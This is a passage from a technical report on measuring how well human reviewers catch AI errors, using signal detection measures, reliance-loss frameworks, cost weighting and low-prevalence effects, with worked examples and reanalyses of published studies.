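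Gaube and colleagues separate intervention from monitoring, because an overseer may recognise a problem but lack the authority, skill or time to act. A d' calculated from overrides can therefore understate how well overseers detect errors. If a nurse spots every wrong dose but can correct only half of them, the catch rate calculated from overrides is 50 per cent. Asking overseers to flag suspected errors, whether or not they can override them, would measure detection better.

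One recent experiment shows how hard it can be to detect wrong advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first block of ten recordings to 60, 50 and zero per cent in the next three. The participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent said without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

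Half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, a step that previous research had found to reduce overreliance. Here it did not improve overall accuracy. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the physicians who answered first overrode 52 per cent of the recommendations, while the others overrode 65 per cent.

The paper reports accuracy but not d' or c. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the physicians became worse at recognising errors or less willing to act on their doubts. For the last block, d' can't be calculated, because the block contained no right advice and so has no needless override rate. Results from the group that answered first hint that the physicians may have become less willing to act. Their unaided accuracy held steady as the AI deteriorated, but their confidence in their own answers fell, as if they blamed themselves for the disagreements.

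### Taking advice after a disagreement

Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to distinguish right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Berger and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for how accurate people will be with AI advice. Let p_H be the person's accuracy alone and p_AI the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, let a_R be the share of right advice that the person adopts and a_W the share of wrong advice that they adopt. On decisions with two possible answers,

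$$\text{accuracy}=p_H\,p_{AI}+p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-a_W)+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,a_R$$

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI both start out right, where the person is right and rejects the AI's wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts the AI's correction. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that their errors are independent of the AI's.

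In the pooled data from the 10 datasets, a_R was 34 per cent and a_W was 20 per cent. With right advice as the signal, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84. That gives a d' of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, where a positive c now means reluctance to take advice. These two values are calculated from the pooled percentages, whereas Berger and colleagues estimated d' and c separately for each dataset. They conclude that people discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice and take too little advice.

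Whether people take too little advice depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. The table below keeps d' at 0.43 and varies the threshold. It uses the paper's pooled frequencies: the person and the AI were both right at first in about 56 per cent of cases, only the AI was right in 21 per cent, and only the person was right in 13 per cent.

| c | Right opposing advice adopted | Wrong opposing advice adopted | Final accuracy |
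|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 (as observed) | 34% | 20% | 74% |
| 0 | 58% | 42% | 76% |
| −0.63 | 80% | 66% | 77% |

People who took much more advice would gain about 4 points of accuracy and match the AI alone, but they would also follow wrong advice more than three times as often. A company that trained its staff to rely on AI more could therefore report better decisions while making severe failures more likely to go uncaught.

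The same frequencies cast doubt on the assumption that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. Both were wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, whereas independence would imply about 7 per cent. The model assumes that the person accepted the AI's advice in all of these cases, so its d' and c describe only the AI errors on which the person was initially right.

A two-stage d' can therefore differ greatly from one based on the four counts. The invented reviewer D switches in two-thirds of disagreements whoever is right, so D's d' for taking advice is 0, while E's is 1.5. When d' is calculated from all 1,000 decisions, with the AI's errors as the signal, it is 1.0 for D and 1.9 for E. D's second d' is above 0 because D knows something about the task. D overrides only after an initial disagreement, and the AI is wrong in a quarter of disagreements but only 2 per cent of agreements.

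Peh and colleagues describe overreliance as too lenient a criterion, meaning that a person is too ready to let the AI's answer stand. Overreliance can also happen because a person cannot tell wrong advice from right advice. D adopts 67 per cent of wrong opposing advice for this reason, and a stricter criterion would make D reject good corrections as often as bad ones.

The pooled adoption rates are rough. In six of the 10 datasets, Berger and colleagues could compare each person's answers with and without advice. Two of these six came from endoscopists who diagnosed the same videos at least two weeks apart, and some of them would have changed some diagnoses without any advice. For the other four, the researchers inferred adoption by comparing a group that saw advice with one that did not. Where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, they set the adoption rate to zero, even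 though there was no disagreement to resolve. This makes people look less willing to take advice than they were. If unanimous agreement was more common when the AI was right, it also makes d' too low.

Berger and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted, in 37 of 41 comparisons, whether people with AI advice would be more or less accurate than the tiebreaker method. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting that the tiebreaker method would be more accurate would have been right in most comparisons.

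### A lower threshold with the same accuracy

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used d' and c to test whether the way an AI presents its help changes how people decide. They gave 290 people word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some included to mislead, and decided whether a particular theme was present. The AI's help came from GPT-4, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 70 per cent.

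One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation, one alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The table shows how each group's threshold differed from that of the group without AI.

| Kind of help | Difference in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
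| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The kind of help had no significant main effect on d'. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups either, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in threshold. People who saw only a recommendation were the fastest, at 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 49 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

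The average threshold without AI was about 1.16. If d' were 1, lowering that threshold by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes that people found from 25 to 37 per cent, and the share of absent themes that they wrongly reported from 5 to 9 per cent.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and argue that it makes people a weaker safeguard. However, the signal in this experiment was a theme in the puzzle, not an error by the AI. A lower c means people were more willing to say a theme was present, which could lead them to accept the AI's answer in one puzzle and reject it in the next. People without AI help rarely reported a theme. If the AI reported themes more often than they did, anyone who followed its advice would have had a lower threshold, whether the advice was right or wrong. Because people started out so cautious, the shift brought them closer to a neutral threshold, and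 whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

To measure reliance with the same data, an analyst would have to sort the puzzles by whether the AI was right. Each person solved ten training puzzles and ten test puzzles, so an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time would have made about three errors per person in the test.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d' but not a different c. But all of the participants were laypeople. Recommendations might also shift the thresholds of knowledgeable people less, even if knowledge has no effect on the threshold on average. Testing that would require comparing how far the thresholds shifted for people who knew more and for people who knew less.

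### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong recommendations. It may well vary more for wrong ones, because some AI errors are glaring and others are almost invisible. Suppose wrong recommendations have an average suspicion of 2, as before, but a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for right recommendations. The usual formula then gives a d' of 1.5 for somebody with a threshold of 1, 2.0 for a threshold of 2, and 2.5 for a threshold of 3. Somebody who became more reluctant to override would appear to have become better at spotting errors.

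Researchers can check this assumption by asking people how sure they are that each recommendation is wrong. Each confidence level then acts as a separate threshold with its own hit rate and false alarm rate. If the two curves are normal with equal spread, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. In the example above, the slope would be 0.5. When the slope is far from 1, the area under the curve of H against F is a safer measure of ability because it does not assume normal distributions. A single accept-or-override answer per case gives only one point, so it cannot test the assumption.

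Rates of 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because z is infinite for both. As Peh and colleagues point out, such rates are common when a test contains few AI errors. The correction they give, known as log-linear, adds half a response to each count:

$$H=\frac{\text{wrong recommendations overridden}+0.5}{\text{wrong recommendations}+1}\qquad F=\frac{\text{right recommendations overridden}+0.5}{\text{right recommendations}+1}$$

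With the correction, an evaluator can score reviewer C, who can't be scored with phi or the standard gamma, but the score is wrong. C overrides nothing, so H becomes 0.5 ÷ 51, F becomes 0.5 ÷ 951, and d' comes out at 0.94, although C reads nothing and has shown no ability to spot errors. The corrected d' is above 0 because half a response is a much larger share of 50 wrong recommendations than of 950 right ones. It would be 0, as it should be, if the numbers of right and wrong recommendations were equal, or if the evaluator made the added amounts proportional to the two totals. C's corrected c of 2.8 is more informative, since it correctly suggests that C hardly ever objects.

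Even without extreme rates, d' is imprecise when the AI makes few errors. A's d' of 2.03 has a standard error of about 0.20, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the 50 wrong recommendations, although there are 19 times as many right ones.

Pooling people's responses reduces the problem of small numbers, but it distorts d' when their thresholds differ. Suppose two reviewers each have a d' of 2. The first has a c of 1, so catches 50 per cent of errors and needlessly overrides 2 per cent of right recommendations. The second has a c of −1, so the corresponding rates are 98 and 50 per cent. Their average rates are 74 and 26 per cent, which give a d' of only 1.28. Berger and colleagues average people's rates within each dataset before calculating d', so their estimates probably understate how well individuals can discriminate.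 A multilevel model avoids this problem by estimating d' and c for each person while using information from the whole group.

### The same d' and different severe failures

None of these refinements would distinguish A from B. The two have the same d' and c, even though B accepts nine severe failures and A accepts only one. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but H gives the same weight to catching a typing error as to catching a fatal dose.

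Calculating d' separately for minor and severe errors, with the same needless override rate for both, does reveal the difference.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| d' for all errors | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| d' for minor errors | 1.78 | 2.29 |
| d' for severe failures | 3.31 | 0.75 |

If A and B each use one threshold for every case, severe failures look obvious to A and almost normal to B. But these scores add no information beyond the catch rates for minor and severe errors, because the needless override rate is the same throughout. They also don't rule out that B notices severe failures but demands more evidence before overriding them, perhaps because overriding an important decision requires a manager's approval.

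An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by sorting all the decisions by their stakes, including those where the AI was right. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions are high-stakes. The AI is right on 190 of them and makes its ten severe failures on the rest. If B needlessly overrides four of the 190, which is about B's usual rate, B is no more reluctant to override when the stakes are high and probably can't recognise severe failures. If B overrides none of the 190, B probably has a higher threshold for overriding the AI on high-stakes decisions, since a reviewer with B's usual rate would override none only about 2 per cent of the time. In the first case B needs training in recognising severe failures, and in the second the organisation could start by dropping the requirement for a manager's approval.

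## Weighing reliance errors by what they cost

Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the same person can appear to rely on AI both too little and too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues point out that people with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers find that most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as overreliance.

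The invented reviewer D is right 89 per cent of the time alone and 93 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone is right 95 per cent of the time, so D seems to underrely on it. But D also seems to overrely, because 40 of D's 70 mistakes come from accepting the AI's errors and only 30 from overriding it when it was right.

The definition also treats every wrong choice alike. Rejecting correct advice hardly matters if the person was about as likely as the AI to be right, but it matters a lot if the AI was far more likely to be right.

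### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues instead compare a person's score with the score an ideally rational person could have achieved from the same information. The ideal person sees the case, the real person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind, and chooses the one with the higher expected score.

Suppose D and E review loan applications. In 80 of their 120 disagreements with the AI, the applicant's file is complete, and the AI is right in 74 of these. In the other 40, the file is incomplete, and the AI is right in 16. The framework then requires five quantities.

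- The *reliance level* is the switch rate under another name.
- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the score from the better of two fixed policies: always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's. Here it is the AI's 95 per cent.
- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the ideal person's score. They take the AI's answer when the file is complete and keep their own when it is not, which settles 74 + 24 = 98 disagreements correctly. With the 860 right answers that the reviewer and the AI share, that makes 95.8 per cent.
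- The *mis-reliant benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the ideal person's score if they have to switch exactly as often as the real person did. They switch where the expected gain is largest.
- B is the score that the real person achieved.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that case-by-case choice can add to the better fixed policy. The framework uses this difference as the unit for two kinds of loss:

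$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Reliance loss is the cost of switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the cost of switching in the wrong cases.

| | D | E | Somebody who always switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Rational baseline | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Rational benchmark | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
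| Mis-reliant benchmark | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Actual accuracy | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

D and E both switch in 80 of the 120 disagreements, the same number as the ideal person. Their reliance level is therefore right, and all of their loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. This resolves the contradiction about D, who doesn't overrely or underrely in the framework's sense but can't tell when to switch.

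A discrimination loss of zero in the last column is evidence of skill only if the person switches in some disagreements and not in others. Someone who always switches also has zero loss, because switching every time leaves no choice about which disagreements to switch in.

### Estimating what an ideal person could have known

The benchmark is easy to calculate here because there are only two kinds of file. Real cases, such as hotel reviews or exam questions, are nearly all different. If every case occurs only once, an analyst who takes the data at face value will assume the ideal person already knew which answer was right. This is overfitting, and for D and E it would give a benchmark of 98 per cent, with all 120 disagreements settled correctly.

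Guo and colleagues use this hindsight score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm, find the best choice for each group, and check the result on data the algorithm has not seen. The true benchmark should be at least that high, since an ideal person could ignore the differences within a group.

The two bounds can lead to different diagnoses. In hindsight the best reliance level is 75 per cent, so D and E underrely at 67 per cent, and each has a reliance loss of 0.33. Against the benchmark based on the two kinds of file, neither has any reliance loss. An analyst should report both bounds and treat a diagnosis that holds under only one of them as unsettled.

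### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, using the upper bound in the main text and the lower bound in an appendix.

In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They did better, and accepted more of the AI's advice, when they saw more information from the AI. The reanalysis shows that in every condition, accepting all of the AI's advice would have beaten people's actual decisions. Even the ideal person barely improved on the AI, so the experiment had little chance of showing people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

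Telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, but reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people work out when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. That is possible, but people can't use overall accuracy alone to identify which reviews the AI got wrong.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than both the AI and people working alone, but adding explanations did not help further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirm that people relied on the AI more than the ideal person would have, with or without explanations,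 but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal person's came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

The loss from relying too much can be small because an ideal person who has to accept a few extra recommendations will pick those where their own answer is only slightly more likely to be right than the AI's. For the LSAT questions, a warning that the AI makes mistakes would therefore have improved people's results little, even if it had brought their reliance down to exactly the right level. They needed help telling which answers were wrong. The framework can't show what kind of help, since people may have misjudged either the AI's chances of being right or their own, and both count as discrimination loss.

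In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The main text of the reanalysis reports less reliance loss among those who predicted first, but the appendix appears to report the opposite. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether predicting first improves reliance.

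### Later work and a blind spot

The framework has a serious gap: it can miss severe failures because its ideal person can only choose between the real person's answer and the AI's, and so is wrong whenever both are wrong. Suppose all ten severe failures are among the 20 errors that E shares with the AI. The baseline, the benchmark and E all include these ten failures, which cancel out when the analyst subtracts one score from another. E's discrimination loss therefore stays at 0.5 however much harm the failures do.

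*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension that removes this restriction by letting the ideal person give any answer that the information supports, including one that neither the person nor the AI gave. The method then measures how much a piece of information could raise the ideal person's score beyond what existing decisions make possible. If E's files contained signs of the shared errors, this method could show that E had failed to use them.

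Their reanalysis of an experiment on deepfake videos suggests that people can leave much of the information in an AI's predictions unused. The AI's predictions carried about 65 per cent of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements carried about 15 per cent. When people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements carried only about 30 per cent, less than half of what they could have got by copying the AI.

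The same paper tested whether an AI helps more when it has information that people lack. In an experiment with 421 people, two AIs predicted house prices almost equally accurately, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. That AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping intervals. The gap widened when the display also highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues from theory that a benchmark score measures an AI's value on its own, whereas an organisation that gives people AI advice needs to know the combined value of the AI's and the person's information.

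All of these methods assume that people had the information and the goal that the analyst attributes to the ideal person, but often they did not. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find shortcomings in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. Raees and Papangelis also find that researchers have not yet agreed on which constructs to use when measuring appropriate reliance.

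### Adding up the costs

None of the three reanalyses gives one kind of mistake more weight than the other, but nothing in the framework requires equal weights. The simplest way to include stakes is to give each kind of mistake a cost and add up the total:

$$\text{total cost}=k\,N_{\text{needless}}+m\,N_{\text{minor}}+s\,N_{\text{severe}}$$

The three counts are needless overrides, accepted minor errors and accepted severe failures. The weights k, m and s represent how harmful each type is, in that order. The table sets k and m to 1 and varies s.

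| Cost of a severe failure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 54 | 126 | 140 |
| 100 | 144 | 936 | 1,040 |
| 1,000 | 1,044 | 9,036 | 10,040 |

When all mistakes have the same weight, A and B have equal totals, and C, who accepts everything, does only slightly worse. When a severe failure has a weight of 100, B's total is six and a half times A's and nearly as high as C's. The weighted total separates A from B because the person who chose the weights had to distinguish severe failures from minor errors. It can be calculated without first answers, and it also counts errors that the reviewer and the AI share. But a single missed severe failure accounts for 100 of A's 144 points, so missing one more would raise A's total to 244.

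### The best threshold for overriding

Costs also determine how much evidence of error a reviewer should need before overriding. Let p be the error base rate. After looking at a case, the odds that the recommendation is wrong are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common this level of suspicion is among wrong recommendations than among right ones. Overriding is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by the cost of accepting an error, exceed the cost of a needless override. Rearranging gives the best threshold:

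$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless override}}{\text{cost of an accepted error}}$$

This is a standard result in signal detection theory. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses a version that also includes payoffs for correct decisions. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) applies the theory to people who work with warning systems.

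The AI in the example is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so if accepting a wrong recommendation costs the same as overriding a right one, the best threshold is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. A reviewer should override only when the signs of trouble are at least 19 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. If a severe failure costs 100, the 50 errors cost 1,040, an average of 20.8 each, and the best threshold falls to 19 ÷ 20.8, or about 0.91. The reviewer should then override even when the evidence slightly favours the AI.

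A and B use a threshold of about 7.9, which follows from their d' and c. They override too readily if all mistakes have the same weight, but not readily enough if severe failures have a weight of 100.

That second verdict needs care because the figure of 0.91 is calculated as if every error had the average cost. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, show that variable costs complicate the choice of a threshold. In their example, a commuter looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive, and cycling in heavy rain is much worse than in light rain. The best threshold for the average cost of getting wet is not midway between the best thresholds for light and heavy rain.

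Severe failures in AI advice may also look more or less suspicious than minor errors. They look much more suspicious to reviewer A and much less suspicious to reviewer B. The table shows what each reviewer's decisions would cost at different thresholds, using the separate d' values for minor and severe errors from the previous section.

| Threshold | Total cost for A | Total cost for B |
|---|---|---|
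| As observed | 144 | 936 |
| Best threshold for the average error cost | 175 | 748 |
| Best threshold for that reviewer | 112 | 690 |

Adopting the threshold of 0.91 would raise A's total cost. A already catches nearly all severe failures, so the change would mainly increase needless overrides, from 20 to about 157. A should become somewhat more suspicious, but not that much. The change would lower B's total cost, but it would still be far higher than A's. Even at B's best threshold, where B would override 38 per cent of correct recommendations, B would let through about three severe failures. Teaching B what severe failures look like would therefore help much more than telling B to be more careful.

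A single threshold also does worse than separate ones if reviewers can see the stakes before they decide. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 decisions are high-stakes, and the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of each group. The best threshold is then 0.19 for high-stakes decisions and 19 for the others.

People probably won't adjust their thresholds that much by themselves. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their thresholds to payoffs. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports an experiment, with about 200 people in each condition, in which participants moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough to maximise their earnings. An organisation that only tells its reviewers which cases are important should expect a similar shortfall.

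### Who sets the weights

Nobody can tell from the data how serious a mistake is. A judge who demands cash bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble harms the defendant, while a judge who releases somebody who then commits a violent crime harms the victim. Defendants, victims and the county that pays for the jail could reasonably disagree about how to weigh these harms.

The organisation that answers for the decisions should set the weights before it sees any results, after hearing from the people the errors would harm. If it sets them afterwards, it can choose who ranks first. For example, if a severe failure has a weight of 100, raising the weight of a needless override from 6 to 7 is enough to put C, who reads nothing, ahead of B.

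Reporting results over a range of weights makes such choices visible. In the table of total costs, A beats B whenever a severe failure has a weight above 1, so people who disagree about whether that weight should be 10 or 1,000 can still agree that A is the better reviewer of the two. The comparison with C depends more on the weights. If a severe failure has a weight of 100, B is better than C only when a needless override has a weight below 6.2, whereas A is better than C up to 45.8. Break-even points like these are often more useful than the totals, because readers can compare them with the weights they would choose themselves.

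Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, turn this idea into a statistical test. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit. Their weighted loss is

$$\text{loss}=\text{share wrongly released}+\ell\times\text{share needlessly given cash bail}$$

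where ℓ is the cost of needless bail relative to a wrongful release. The test sorts the possible values of ℓ into those for which advice reduces the loss, those for which it increases the loss, and those for which the data can't tell.

Their design also avoids the problem of selective labels, at least for this comparison. The problem is that nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done if released without a deposit. But randomisation makes the two groups of defendants alike on average. If the judge releases more people who stay out of trouble when the recommendation is visible, the judge must also be imposing needless bail on that many fewer people. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in loss between the groups without knowing the total loss in either.

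When the errors were weighted equally, the recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and it tended to recommend more needless bail. Someone who gave little weight to needless bail might therefore rate the tool more favorably.

Another option is to average the results over a range of weights. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes this for scores that grade predicted probabilities, but only over cost ratios that are plausible for the decision at hand. Standard versions of these scores also include implausible ratios. For a fixed set of acceptances and overrides, averaging over the weight given to a severe failure achieves little. The total cost rises linearly with that weight, so the average equals the total at the average weight, and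 it hides any weight at which the ranking changes.

### Experiments that pay the same for every case

Weights chosen afterwards can show how much people's mistakes would have cost, but not what people would have done if they had faced those costs. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend using the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them. In one of their examples, people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed:

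| | On time | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

With these scores, the best choice is to book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36 per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent. Somebody who expects a 40 per cent chance of delay and earns the same for every right answer should therefore book the flight, but an analyst who applied the unequal scores would count that decision as a mistake.

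Most experiments on AI advice are open to this problem. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions by crowd workers with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, and performance bonuses were most often based on accuracy. Some schemes added penalties, for example by paying 5 cents for a right prediction and deducting 2 cents for a wrong one, but this still treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

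At 5 cents per right answer, A and B would each earn $47.75 for 1,000 decisions, and C would earn $47.50 without reading anything. The bonus so gives people almost no reason to check the AI's advice, and no extra reason to check it where a mistake would be severe. If B accepts nine severe failures in such an experiment, nobody can tell whether B would also accept them at work.

Raising the stakes of the whole task does not solve this. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked people to diagnose a fictional bone disease from X-rays of cartoon creatures. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they would lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. The other group was told that it was life-threatening and that they would lose some of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. Among the 52 people analysed, the higher-stakes group spent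 longer on each diagnosis with AI support but accepted more of the AI's errors.

The result is a reason not to assume that people who take a task more seriously will catch more errors. However, the study was small, and the two groups rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, so the higher-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. The stakes also varied between groups and not between decisions, as Johnson notes, so the experiment could not test whether people check an X-ray more carefully when a mistake on it would be worse.

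Testing whether people adjust their thresholds to the cost of errors requires varying the stakes from case to case. For example, a participant might lose 1p for most mistakes but £1 for accepting a wrong recommendation in a case marked as high-stakes. The researchers would also have to mark many cases in which the AI is right, or participants could infer its errors from the label. Researchers could then compare catch rates and needless override rates between marked and unmarked cases to see how far people's thresholds move towards the best ones.

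## Measuring reliance when failures are rare and severe

An evaluator can tell A from B by calculating the catch rate separately for severe failures. A catches nine of the ten severe failures (90 per cent) and B catches one (10 per cent). Both rates are rough because there are so few cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 55 to 100 per cent for A and about 0 to 45 per cent for B.

Those intervals do not overlap, so ten severe failures are enough to show that A catches more of them than B, but too few to show that A is good enough. A reviewer whose long-run catch rate was only 60 per cent would still catch at least nine out of ten failures about one time in 20.

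### How many severe failures a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5 per cent of severe failures. Somebody with a miss rate of m catches n severe failures in a row with probability

$$(1-m)^n$$

A reviewer with a miss rate of 5 per cent has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, of catching all 60 failures, so a reviewer who does catch all 60 probably misses fewer than 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who catches all n severe failures probably has a miss rate below about 3 ÷ n.

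If a reviewer misses one severe failure, the number of severe failures needed for the test rises from 60 to 93. Even a good reviewer who misses only 2 per cent of severe failures has a 70 per cent chance of missing at least one of 60.

Ordinary work supplies these cases slowly:

| Severe failures | Decisions needed, on average, to see 60 | Time at 100 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 60 working days |
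| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | Almost 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | About 27 years |

Long before 27 years are up, the organisation will have replaced the AI and probably the reviewer too.

Combining results from many reviewers is faster, but the result describes the group and can hide individuals who miss most severe failures. If 18 reviewers catch 90 per cent of severe failures, as A does, and two catch 10 per cent, as B does, the average is still 82 per cent.

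The arithmetic also assumes that the 60 failures are independent. If an AI confuses milligrams with micrograms, it may recommend 60 fatal doses for the same reason, and a nurse who knows about the fault will catch them all. Those 60 catches are good evidence that the nurse can catch this fault, but they provide very little evidence about whether the nurse would catch a different one.

Organisations also often learn of a severe failure only because somebody caught it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes this problem in radiology, where a patient with a missed tumour may never return to the clinic, so nobody finds out about the error. If only three of the nine severe failures B accepted come to light, B's record shows one caught and three missed, a catch rate of 25 per cent instead of the true 10.

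### Common in the test, rare at work

Testing people on cases in which the AI is often wrong gives researchers more errors to study. If half the recommendations are wrong, 120 cases include 60 errors. But people search differently when what they are looking for is common, so the results may not show how well they catch rare errors.

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where the share was 50 per cent.

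| | At work (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

At work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The missed cancers were therefore visible, at least to someone who expected to find them.

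The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference. Only one radiologist read each case at work, which leaves the 30 per cent miss rate uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Motivation is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it should have made the radiologists miss fewer cancers at work, where they believed that they were examining real patients. The result also matches earlier laboratory experiments with untrained people. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites one in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

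Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. A leading explanation, which Kunar summarises, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Both may have happened in the mammogram study, where false alarms fell from 27 to 20 per cent and misses rose from 12 to 30 per cent. Under signal detection theory, raising the threshold enough to explain the fall in false alarms would have increased misses only to about 17 per cent. The rest of the increase would need another cause, such as shorter searches.

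Needing more evidence is often sensible, because a faint sign of trouble is more likely to be a false alarm when trouble is rare. The table shows how large this effect could be for a reviewer who can tell wrong advice from right advice as well as A can, and who always uses the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Catch rate | Needless override rate |
|---|---|---|
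| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 0.01% |

This reviewer would look like a strong safeguard in a test where the AI is wrong half the time, but would catch almost nothing at work with an AI that errs once in 200 decisions. Real people probably adjust less than this, and anyone who gives extra weight to severe failures should adjust less. Still, a catch rate measured on a test full of errors is best treated as an upper limit on the catch rate at work.

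Some calculations earlier in this report kept A's catch rate at 50 per cent while the AI improved. In practice, this effect would probably lower it. Better AI is still not more dangerous overall, because the reviewer accepts fewer wrong recommendations. In the table, these fall from 3.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent of all decisions as the AI improves, even though the catch rate drops sharply.

### Missed cancers and missed AI errors

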